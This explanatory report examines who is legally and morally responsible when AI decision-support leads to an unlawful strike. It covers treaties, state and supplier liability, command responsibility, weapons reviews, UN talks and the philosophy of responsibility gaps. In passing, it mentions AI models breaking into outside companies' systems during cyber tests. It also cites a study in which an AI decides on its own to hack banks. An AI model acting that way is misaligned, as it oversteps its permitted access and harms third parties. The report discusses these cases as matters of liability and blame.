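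Kane and Chaudhry add that the Pentagon took on more suppliers without adding evaluation facilities, staff or legal capacity. If each of the eight suppliers released a new model every two months, the Pentagon would have 48 models a year to test. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the contracts require such tests, because most of the terms are secret. A ministry could publish the clauses on testing, records and incidents while keeping prices and technical details confidential, much as OpenAI published part of its agreement.

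## Who is legally responsible for an unlawful strike?

People near a target are not parties to the contract between the army and its supplier, so if a strike breaks the law, their chance of redress depends on international law, criminal law and the ordinary law on civil claims. A hypothetical case can illustrate how each applies.

During a war between two states, an army uses a decision-support system to look for enemy headquarters. The system labels a clinic a command post, with 91 per cent confidence, because ambulances with tall aerials keep stopping there. An analyst passes the label on, a colonel approves the strike, and a missile kills 14 patients and staff. The health ministry had sent the army the clinic's coordinates months earlier, but nobody had loaded them into the system.

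### Which treaties bind which states

All states have joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions, which protect medical units. More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I of 1977, which has more detailed rules on attacks, commanders' duties and new weapons. The Rome Statute, with more than 120 members, set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes.

| State | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute |
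|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed, never ratified | Not a member |
| Israel | Never signed | Not a member |
| Iran | Signed, never ratified | Not a member |
| Russia | Bound | Not a member |
| China | Bound | Not a member |
| Ukraine | Bound | Member since 2025, but claims a seven-year exemption for war crimes by its own nationals |
| Britain, France, Australia | Bound | Members |

States outside the Protocol must still follow customary law, the rules that states treat as binding whether or not they have signed a treaty. The United States accepts that attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and take precautions, but disputes some of the Protocol's other rules.

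The ICC can also try a non-member's soldiers for crimes on a member's territory, a power that the United States rejects. An American colonel who hit a clinic in Ukraine could in principle face trial at the ICC. Neither the United States nor Iran is a member, so the court has no jurisdiction over the Minab strike unless Iran accepts its jurisdiction over the case or the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto, refers the case.

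### The state

The clinic's own state has the broadest claim. It must show that the attacking state broke an international obligation and that the conduct is attributable to that state. Attribution is easy, because a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do in their official role, even against orders, and the software is part of their equipment. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, governments confirmed in 2022 that "every internationally wrongful act of a State" makes that state responsible, including acts that involve autonomous weapons.

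A claim against the state does not require proof of what the colonel was thinking. The failure to load the coordinates is good evidence that the army did not take feasible precautions, which is itself a breach. The claim is harder to make if the army did everything feasible. Britain and the United States judge attackers on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so in their view an honest and reasonable mistake is not a breach. Some lawyers think that attacking a clinic is a breach whatever the attacker believed, and that a reasonable mistake excuses only the individuals.

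A state's legal responsibility is hard to enforce. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if both consent. After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, Iran sued the United States there, relying partly on a 1955 treaty of friendship. In 1996 the United States settled, paying the families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability. The United States has since left that treaty, so Iran could not use it to sue over Minab.

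The families of the dead have even fewer options. If they sue in their own country, the attacking state can claim immunity, which the International Court of Justice upheld in 2012 for the wartime acts of armed forces. If the attacker is the United States, American law bars claims over combat and claims that arise abroad. Some countries are more open to such claims. In 2022 a court in The Hague held the Dutch state liable for bombing a residential compound in Afghanistan in 2007, because the state had not adequately shown why it considered the compound a military target. An army that had not kept the software's records of the clinic could lose a similar case for lack of evidence.

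### The colonel

A criminal court cares a great deal about what the colonel was thinking. Lawyers distinguish four states of mind:

- Intent: the colonel wanted to hit a clinic.
- Knowledge: the colonel was practically certain that it was one.
- Recklessness: the colonel knew of a substantial risk that it was one and went ahead.
- Negligence: the colonel should have noticed the risk but did not.

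Under the Rome Statute, intentionally directing an attack against a hospital that is not a military objective is a war crime. Unless a crime has its own rule, the prosecution must prove intent and knowledge, and ICC judges have interpreted this general test to exclude recklessness. A colonel who sincerely believed the label would therefore be acquitted, even if the belief was careless.

Additional Protocol I may allow a conviction on a lower standard of intent than the ICC requires. It requires states to prosecute people who "wilfully" attack civilians. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled in the case of Stanislav Galić, a general in the siege of Sarajevo, that "wilfully" covers recklessness but not negligence. If the colonel's screen warned that the list of protected sites was four months out of date, and the colonel understood the risk and approved the strike anyway,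 a national court that followed the Galić ruling might convict, but the ICC probably would not. The same difference between courts would matter in a prosecution based on the UN mission's finding that US forces were reckless in Minab.

Known error rates make recklessness harder to judge. If one label in ten is wrong, the chance that a list of 50 approved targets contains at least one mistake is

1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 0.995

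A colonel who approves many targets, knowing that each has a 10 per cent chance of being a mistake, is practically certain to hit at least one wrong building. Prosecutors usually charge particular attacks, so the 10 per cent risk would probably count rather than the near-certainty of some error. That favours a commander who approves many moderately doubtful targets over one who approves a single very doubtful one, although the first commander may kill more civilians.

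Only prosecutors can bring such charges at the ICC, though victims can send them evidence and take part in a trial. Charging the analyst or the supplier's engineers would be at least as hard, since they too would have had to know what they were contributing to.

### The colonel's superiors

Command responsibility makes superiors liable for crimes they did not order. Under the Rome Statute, a prosecutor must show that the commander had effective control of the forces, knew or should have known that they were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or have them punished. The crimes must also have resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

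The general in charge can be held liable under a lower standard than the colonel, "should have known", but only for a crime that a subordinate committed. If the colonel had been knowingly attacking clinics for weeks, the general could be guilty for failing to notice. But if the analyst and the colonel both honestly trusted the label, neither committed a crime, so the general could not be liable on this basis.

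Software cannot be the subordinate offender that command responsibility requires, because it cannot form an intent and no court can try it. Courts or lawmakers could extend the doctrine to treat the system as a subordinate whose errors the general should have known about. Some of the general's duties would carry over, because a general can stop a faulty program from running. But the duty to punish offenders makes no sense for software, and the general would be convicted of a war crime that nobody had committed with a guilty mind. A separate offence of fielding a system with known and serious faults would describe the wrong more accurately.

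The Cove calls Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I the legal anchor for shared accountability. It proposes that, after each AI-recommended strike, staff record the model used, its confidence score and how they verified the target. The articles are wider than the Rome Statute in one respect, since commanders must also prevent breaches that are not crimes, and their liability may be disciplinary. But the articles still concern the actions of people under a commander's control. The record would be valuable mainly because it could show that an analyst skipped a check.

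### Military discipline

Armed forces can punish conduct that falls well short of a war crime. Under American military law, an officer commits an offence by neglecting a duty, even without meaning any harm. The prosecution must prove that the duty existed, that the officer knew or reasonably should have known of it, and that the officer neglected it. If a standing order required someone to load the health ministry's coordinates every week, neglect of that duty is the easiest offence to prove, and the person charged may be a junior data officer rather than the colonel.

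Breaking the law of armed conflict does not always lead to prosecution. In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a building that the Taliban had seized. US investigators found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. The military disciplined 16 people, with measures including reprimands and removal from command, but filed no criminal charges. The general in charge explained that the term "war crime" was typically reserved for intentional acts. No modern AI was involved, so software does not explain the lack of charges.

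The main weakness of discipline is that only the military can start it. Victims cannot appeal if commanders decide to do nothing, and those commanders may have approved the faulty system themselves.

### The supplier

The families could also sue the company that made the software. They would have to prove that a defect in the software or the company's negligence caused the deaths. The company will argue that the colonel, not the software, decided to strike. This argument is weaker if the company designed the screen for decisions made in seconds.

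In the United States, a supplier has a further defence. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia, and its co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed, because it opened outwards and the water pressure held it shut. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a military contractor escapes liability for a design defect under state law if it meets three conditions:

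1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The first condition is hard for sellers of ready-made AI to meet. The court gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number. The government has then shown no particular interest in how the hatch opens, so the courts have no government decision to protect. Buying a general-purpose AI model without changes seems very similar. The maker of a system built to a detailed military specification would be easier to defend.

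Under the second condition, an error limit that improves safety could also help the supplier in court. If the contract requires at least 90 per cent of labels to be correct, and the system achieves this, the clinic may count as one of the errors that the government agreed to accept. An army can reduce this problem by setting a separate, much stricter limit for protected buildings.

The third condition covers only dangers the supplier knows about. If a supplier's own tests showed that its system labelled ambulances as command vehicles, the supplier would lose the defence by keeping quiet. However, a supplier that had never tested the system on ambulances would have had nothing to disclose. Buyers can require such tests before they pay.

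Families of people killed in combat can also find it hard to sue. Relatives of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and the makers of the Aegis system, and in 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed both claims in *Koohi v. United States*. It reasoned that Congress had excluded combat from the duty of care that normally supports such claims. In November 2025 the Supreme Court heard *Hencely v. Fluor*, a case about whether contractors keep similar protection when they break their contract or disobey military instructions. The government may also keep the evidence out of court as a state secret.

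### Reviews before anyone fires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I is meant to catch problems earlier by requiring a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not bound by the article but reviews weapons under its own policy. States carry out these reviews themselves and need not publish the results. Many parties to the Protocol are not known to have a regular review procedure.

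The clinic's patients have no claim of their own over a missing review, because states owe the duty of review to each other. A state that complained would still have to show that a review would have made a difference.

The software in this case may escape review for two reasons. One is that it only advises, so it is disputed whether it counts as a "means or method of warfare". A word processor in a headquarters clearly does not, but the case is much stronger for a program that determines which buildings officers look at, because it shapes how the force fights. The sensible test is how the output is used, and software that produces labels for a target list should meet it.

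The other reason is that software changes. Lawyers may review a version that labels clinics correctly, and the supplier may then retrain it on new images a month later. An army officer writing in The Cove says that Australia has committed itself to a review when it acquires a system, and proposes another whenever the underlying model of a decision-support system is updated, retrained or replaced. Lawyers still disagree about whether Article 36 already requires this.

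The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS covers modifications, but only to autonomous weapons. Under it, states should review modifications that have a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects, and each state would judge what is significant. A developer might sincerely describe the retraining as a routine fix because nobody had measured its effect on clinics. A full legal review of every monthly update would overwhelm most legal offices, so reviews need a trigger. A test result, such as any rise in the share of protected buildings that the system mislabels, would be a better trigger than the state's own judgement.

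The draft said that states "should" conduct these reviews "in addition to their legal obligations". Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) asked for that phrase to be deleted, because many states already have a legal duty to review weapons under Article 36. The objection is fair, since the wording could make an existing duty look optional.

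### Bad enforcement or a gap in the law?

The outcome of the clinic case depends heavily on what the colonel knew.

| The colonel's state of mind | The state | The ICC, if it has jurisdiction | A court that accepts recklessness | Discipline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew it was a clinic | Responsible | Guilty | Guilty | Court martial |
| Understood a serious risk and went ahead | Responsible | Probably not guilty | Possibly guilty | Likely |
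| Carelessly missed the risk | Probably responsible | Not guilty | Not guilty | Possible |
| Took reasonable care, like everyone else | Disputed | Not guilty | Not guilty | No grounds |

Those who think existing law suffices can point to the first three rows. In each, the state is responsible or probably responsible, and the families get nothing only because no court will hear them. In this view, the remedy is to enforce existing rules. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that the United States and Russia, among others, opposed new binding rules on autonomous weapons because they considered existing law sufficient. The Kunduz strike is evidence that enforcement failed long before armies used modern AI. But the argument that existing law suffices is less convincing from governments that also shield their soldiers from ICC prosecution.

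Others see a gap in the law itself, and their best evidence is the last row. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?*, an opinion article, cites the law professor Laurie Blank on "temporal accountability collapse". The error may have happened during training, years before the strike, which makes it hard to trace the link between the person who made it and the person who died. The article goes too far in concluding that officers who approve AI-generated targets verify nothing, because they can still send a drone to look at a target even though they cannot inspect the model's reasoning.

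The situation in the last row predates AI. An army without software can also hit a clinic after a reasonable mistake, and the law has always tolerated that. AI could make such cases more common, because each person in the chain can reasonably rely on the one before, and the last can rely on a system that has passed its tests. The size of the gap will depend on what courts and armies consider reasonable. An army can know that its system confuses ambulances with command vehicles only if someone has measured the error. If it does know, striking on the label alone is careless, and the case belongs in a higher row of the table.

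In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots told the UN group that responsibility is meaningful only if people have meaningful control over the weapon. This is largely true of criminal liability, where prosecutors must show that a person understood what would happen. But it is too broad for states, which are responsible for what their forces do, however little control an operator had.

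Responsible Statecraft proposes that armed forces disclose how an algorithm contributed to a strike, that independent investigators have binding access, as in civil aviation, and that a treaty create liability for civilian harm caused by AI. Independent investigation would probably help most, because almost every route above depends on records that the attacker holds. But aviation accident investigators look for causes to prevent the next crash and deliberately do not assign blame, so under a similar model the clinic's families might learn what happened without anyone being convicted.

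### War torts

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, instead proposed closing the gap through tort law, which lets victims of civil wrongs claim compensation whether or not anyone committed a crime. In a 2016 article, *War Torts*, she argued that autonomous weapons could commit serious violations of the law of war without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and that states should be liable for those violations. In a 2022 article with the same main title, she extended the proposal to all armed conflict. States would pay for the civilian harm they caused, whether or not the attack was lawful.

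Under the wider version, the clinic's families would have to show who fired the missile, what harm it did and that the victims were civilians, but not that the colonel was careless or the software defective. War crimes trials would continue for people who acted with a guilty mind. A 1972 convention set a precedent for liability without fault between states by requiring a state that launches a space object to pay for damage the object does on the ground. The Soviet Union paid Canada three million Canadian dollars after a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris there in 1978.

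States already pay for some deaths, but the amounts depend on politics. The airliner settlement gave $300,000 for each victim who earned a wage and $150,000 for each who did not. After the Kunduz strike, the US military gave families $6,000 for each person killed. A fixed scheme would at least pay the same amount for similar deaths.

Critics object that rich states might treat compensation as a fee for permission to kill civilians, and that paying for lawful attacks could blur the difference between a tragedy and a crime. They also warn that an enemy could place troops among civilians to increase what the attacker owes, and that a poor state defending itself in its own cities could owe more than it can afford. The first two objections are manageable, since drivers pay for accidents and nobody thinks this permits murder. The burden on a poor defender is more serious and might require an exception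 or a shared fund.

The greatest difficulty is getting states to agree, because those that fight the most wars would pay the most and can refuse to join. The satellite treaty was easier to agree on because a falling satellite was a rare accident that every launching state wanted to avoid. A government could still adopt a national scheme for its own strikes, starting with those in which AI proposed the target.

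### What the UN talks have produced

The accountability section of the UN group's December 2025 draft starts from the principle that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". It requires states to ensure that individuals are accountable, operate the weapons within a human chain of command and have internal procedures for investigating possible violations. It provides no compensation for victims, no duties for suppliers and no outside court. According to the ICRC, the July 2026 draft required the operation of these weapons to be traceable and explainable. This would help investigators more than another statement of principle.

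The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. At a meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced far-reaching changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control.

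Austria, Brazil and five other countries then proposed that states begin negotiating binding rules. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. States reached a compromise after 4 a.m. on 21 November. They agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports, but did not commit to making it binding.

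These talks go beyond general discussion because the experts now have a subject, an agreed set of elements and a date. But the treaty's members decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block the result. Some observers told Farge that states should be ready to move the talks elsewhere. Governments did this for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Both went ahead without the United States, Russia or Israel, and five European states left the mine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared Russia. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could set a standard for its members but would not bind the most important armies.

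Even a binding accord might not help the clinic's patients. The agreed definition covers weapons that engage targets without a human operator intervening, and a colonel approved this strike.

### Liability bills in Congress

In the United States, members of Congress are considering whether AI developers should pay for the harm their systems do. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

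The SAFE AI Act, whose sponsors include one Republican, goes further. Its outline mentions civil penalties for companies that break the rules, which normally go to the government rather than to victims (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The discussion draft that followed would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Congress has not passed the bill, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

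The clause best fits an agent that acts on its own, like the models that broke into outside companies' systems during cyber tests in 2026. The clinic's families would have to argue that a wrong label is an "action" against them, even though a colonel decided to strike. They would also have to overcome the protection that courts have given contractors in combat. If Congress wants developers to be liable for military uses, the bill will have to say so and clearly remove that protection.

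## Can a machine's error leave no one to blame?

A liability law can settle who pays for a wrong label, but people can owe money without having done anything wrong. Whether anyone deserves blame is a moral question, and some philosophers think that as machines learn more for themselves, it will more often be true that nobody does. They use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine causes harm and we cannot fairly hold any person responsible for it.

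The term comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, where control means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through the operating manual. Someone who uses a candle as intended and burns the house down is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

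Learning machines upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that learns from its camera which ground is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. No operator steered it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle acted on what it had learned after landing. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors to improve, so its maker cannot prevent them all beforehand.

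This fits an AI agent that has a memory and changes through use better than it fits a typical recognition model, which an army can freeze and test to measure its error rate. Matthias replies that a statistic cannot rule out a particular error. That may excuse the maker from blame for one mislabelled lorry, but the maker still chose to sell a product with a known error rate. Matthias accepts that a maker who hides the product's dangers may be responsible for selling it.

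### Sparrow's case against autonomous weapons

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, used the gap to argue that some weapons are wrong to use at all. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not misread the situation. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so whom should we try? The argument has four premises:

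1. An army fights justly only if we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. We cannot hold the programmers responsible if they warned the army of the weapon's limits, or if it made choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. We cannot hold the commander responsible, because the orders influenced the weapon's choice but did not determine it.
4. We cannot hold the machine responsible, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.

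Sparrow concludes that it is wrong to deploy such weapons. Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, distinguishes this objection from practical worries about proliferation or abuse by states. The objection would still apply if only careful governments had the weapons.

Sparrow gives two main reasons for the first premise. First, an army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and the victims' families are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Second, if nobody could identify the culprits, courts could not prosecute war crimes, and armies would behave worse. Sparrow accepts that war includes occasional accidental deaths for which nobody is responsible, and objects only to weapons that typically cause such deaths.

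Sparrow's argument is also narrower than its title suggests, because it applies only to future machines that really make their own choices. He agrees that commanders are responsible for existing weapons, much as they are for artillery shells that land off target.

### Can we punish the machine?

The premise about the machine is the strongest. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023) describes a proposal to penalise AI systems by restricting their tasks or rewriting their code. But *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2013) points out that correcting a robot's program leaves the original killing unpunished. Fines work on companies only because they hurt the people behind them. Sparrow adds that if a machine could suffer in a way that moved us, we would have to care about its death as we do about a soldier's, so there would be little point in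 sending it to fight in a soldier's place.

### Is the commander really blameless?

The premise about the commander is much weaker. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own choices but are too young to bear full responsibility for them. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) use this comparison to challenge the argument. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted and armed children in central Africa, and he is plainly responsible for the killings they committed even though he did not control each child's choices. Kony's case is easy because he wanted atrocities, but Simpson and Müller argue that negligence is enough, because anyone who gives a dangerous task to someone unfit for it is responsible for the result.

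By the same reasoning, a commander who knows that a drone confuses lorries with army trucks is to blame for sending it into a valley full of farm traffic. This reply works for autonomous weapons because it concerns the decision to deploy them. It does not cover a commander who had good evidence that the drone was safe to use there.

Another reply is that an officer approved the target and could have refused. This applies only to decision-support systems, and Sparrow doubts that it always works even for them, because a pilot may have to rely on software that marks aircraft as friend or foe. A pilot who had no other information and no time to get any is hard to blame for believing the display. Blame is fairer when an officer had two days and a drone overhead but did not use them to check the target.

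### Sharing responsibility, or accepting it in advance

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command solves Sparrow's problem. Navies already hold captains responsible in this way, and a captain can lose command over a collision that happened while they were asleep. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, explains that leaders have a duty to build organisations that act responsibly without constant supervision. Oimann adds that involving more people does not in itself reduce anyone's responsibility, because there is no fixed amount to divide up. In some cases a group is at fault although no single member is.

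Oimann is less sure that the chain of command can include an autonomous weapon. Commanders train their soldiers, but other people largely determine how the weapon behaves, so it is unclear how much a commander should have known. A decision-support system is less of a problem, because a person who reports to a superior still makes each decision.

Champagne and Tonkens suggest "blank check" responsibility, in which a president or general would publicly agree in advance, as a condition of holding office, to take the blame for whatever the robots did. If nobody of sufficient rank agreed, the robots should not be used. This gives leaders a strong reason to insist on good tests and ensures that someone has to answer for an autonomous weapon. It adds less to decision support, where officers already sign for each target.

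But signing does not make a careful person guilty. If the general tested the robots thoroughly and they still bombed the surrendering soldiers, punishing the general would give the families someone to blame who was not at fault. Champagne and Tonkens admit that their scheme resembles scapegoating and rely on consent to make it fair. Consent protects an officer less when promotion depends on signing.

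### Deaths that are nobody's fault

Simpson and Müller also challenge Sparrow's first premise, arguing that engineers already accept some deaths for which nobody is to blame. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys a bridge, and a stronger bridge would have wasted money needed elsewhere, the deaths are tragic but nobody did wrong. They call the required reliability a tolerance level. For a weapon, regulators might allow one attack on a civilian for every 100 on combatants. If engineers met that limit and commanders used the weapon as specified, nobody would be to blame for the remaining errors.

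To justify any such limit, they set two conditions. The weapon must put enemy civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. They explain why the distribution of risk matters with an example of 20 million people:

| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
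| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times less safe than before, and those people could reasonably object. Policy G is also unequal, but it makes everyone safer. Simpson and Müller compare a good autonomous weapon to G because it removes one side's soldiers from danger and reduces the danger to the other side's civilians. A weapon that protected soldiers by endangering civilians would be more like F.

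This is the best reply to Sparrow, and it applies to decision support as well. But it depends on error rates that armed forces have not published, and it assumes that the war would happen anyway. If governments start more wars because their own soldiers are safe, civilians could face more danger overall even though each attack is more accurate. The reply also fits Sparrow's example of a massacre poorly, because Simpson and Müller apply it to machines whose goals people have set. They hold those who deploy a more independent machine responsible for its unjust killings.

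### Blame, answerability and repair

The word "responsible" has three meanings, and people are often responsible in one sense but not another. They deserve blame if they did wrong. They are answerable if they have to explain and justify their decisions. They have a duty to repair if they have to make up for the harm, for example by paying compensation or correcting the fault.

If a drone has passed demanding tests and the commander uses it within its limits, but it destroys a flour merchant's lorry, perhaps nobody deserves blame. The commander can still explain why the army used that drone on that road, and the state can compensate the driver's family. Simpson and Müller make a similar point about a malaria drug that causes hallucinations in a few patients. The maker may owe them compensation even if it was right to sell the drug.

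The gap can also be in answerability alone. If commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike, as CNN's sources say, some of them may well deserve blame. But the Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the families have received no proper explanation.

These distinctions weaken Sparrow's first premise. When families want to know why a relative died, an army can answer them without finding anyone guilty. Sparrow's point about war crimes trials does require blame, but only if a person has committed a crime. A ban on all autonomous weapons therefore needs more support than the possibility that no one is to blame for a death.

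Compensation does not meet every need, though. Oimann cites the philosopher John Danaher, who describes a "retribution gap" in which people want to punish someone for a serious harm, but there may be no suitable person to punish. That wish deserves to be taken seriously, but punishing an innocent officer would only add another injustice.

### Why a log is not enough

In The Forge, an Australian defence publication, Nicholas Carroll recommends that military AI systems log their decisions. Filler uses "traceability" to mean the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, and distinguishes it from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the consequences.

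A log of the warehouse strike might record the model's score of 87 per cent, the eleven seconds an analyst kept the file open and a colonel's approval three minutes later. It would not show whether eleven seconds was too short, who set that pace, or whether someone should have tested the model on flour lorries. To answer those questions, investigators need a standard of proper conduct and access to the people who made the earlier decisions. Someone must also have the power to impose consequences. Oimann points out that tracing causes shows who contributed to a death, but a person can contribute without being at fault.

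Logs are still useful because, as Filler notes, they can record what people considered and rejected more objectively than human memory does. Carroll also wants armed forces to define who validates, approves and monitors each system, which would give investigators more information. Without those definitions, a log could mislead investigators, because it is likely to record an operator's clicks in detail but omit a manager's decision to cut testing.

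### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that people will find someone to blame too easily, which is the opposite of a responsibility gap. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a technology they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

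At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off cooling pumps and made a small failure much worse. The control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was left, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters, but early headlines blamed human error.

In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft and crashed, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion. But the sensor fault was already known, and Airbus had begun to fix it on other aircraft. The pilots also could not feel each other's inputs through the controls, and the stall warning came back whenever they began to correct the stall.

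Elish objects to ending the inquiry with the operators, without claiming that they made no mistakes. Elish also describes a counterexample, the Therac-25, a machine that gave cancer patients massive radiation overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, partly because the technicians could not have seen the fault and investigators had months to find it before the story broke. These are a few well-chosen cases, so they show how blame can shift but not how often it does.

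A targeting officer with ninety seconds to approve a strike is in much the same position as those pilots, with formal authority but a display that someone else designed. Senator Schiff's proposal to hold one designated commander accountable for each engagement could create a crumple zone unless investigators also examine the people who chose, tested and supplied the system.

Leaders can also use a machine to avoid blame. Filler calls this a "moral car wash", in which confidence scores and approval procedures let leaders feel that the system authorised the violence. After a single strike, senior officers can cite the software while a junior officer loses their career.

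### How people assign blame

In 2019 the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues published three surveys about a military dilemma in which a drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI had to decide whether to strike a terrorist compound and risk killing a child. Among participants willing to judge the machines morally, more than 80 per cent thought the agent should strike, whether it was the pilot, the drone or the AI. But they blamed the pilot and the machines differently for launching or cancelling the strike, apparently because they saw the pilot as part of a chain of command that could justify the action.

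More recent experiments use civilian cases. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) asked people to divide responsibility between an adviser and someone who followed the advice. Human advisers who recommended acting unselfishly received an average score of 37.5 and AI advisers 34.95, where a higher score meant more responsibility for the adviser. The difference is statistically significant but tiny, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. People also did not punish someone more for following an AI's advice than for following a human's. If this carries over to war, people will hold officers who follow software's advice very slightly more responsible than those who follow a human analyst's, but will not want to punish them more.

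People seem to put more blame on whoever carries out the act. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an AI or a person was told to make money and independently decided to hack banks. Participants put more blame on whichever of the two did the hacking. This suggests that the public may blame an autonomous weapon for its own strike, even though the weapon cannot be held accountable, and blame the officer when software only advises. However, the hacking was deliberate, so the finding may not apply to most targeting errors, which are unintentional.

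Studies of automated cars have produced conflicting results on how much people blame a machine that errs. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one in which people blamed the automated driver less when it and a human both made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. The paper's own design compares how mock jurors divide fault when they can and cannot assign some of it to the AI. Researchers could adapt it to a military setting by giving jurors the case of the officer with ninety seconds, then varying the time available and whether they can blame the supplier. If Elish is right, the officer's share of the blame will stay high even when there was no time to check anything.
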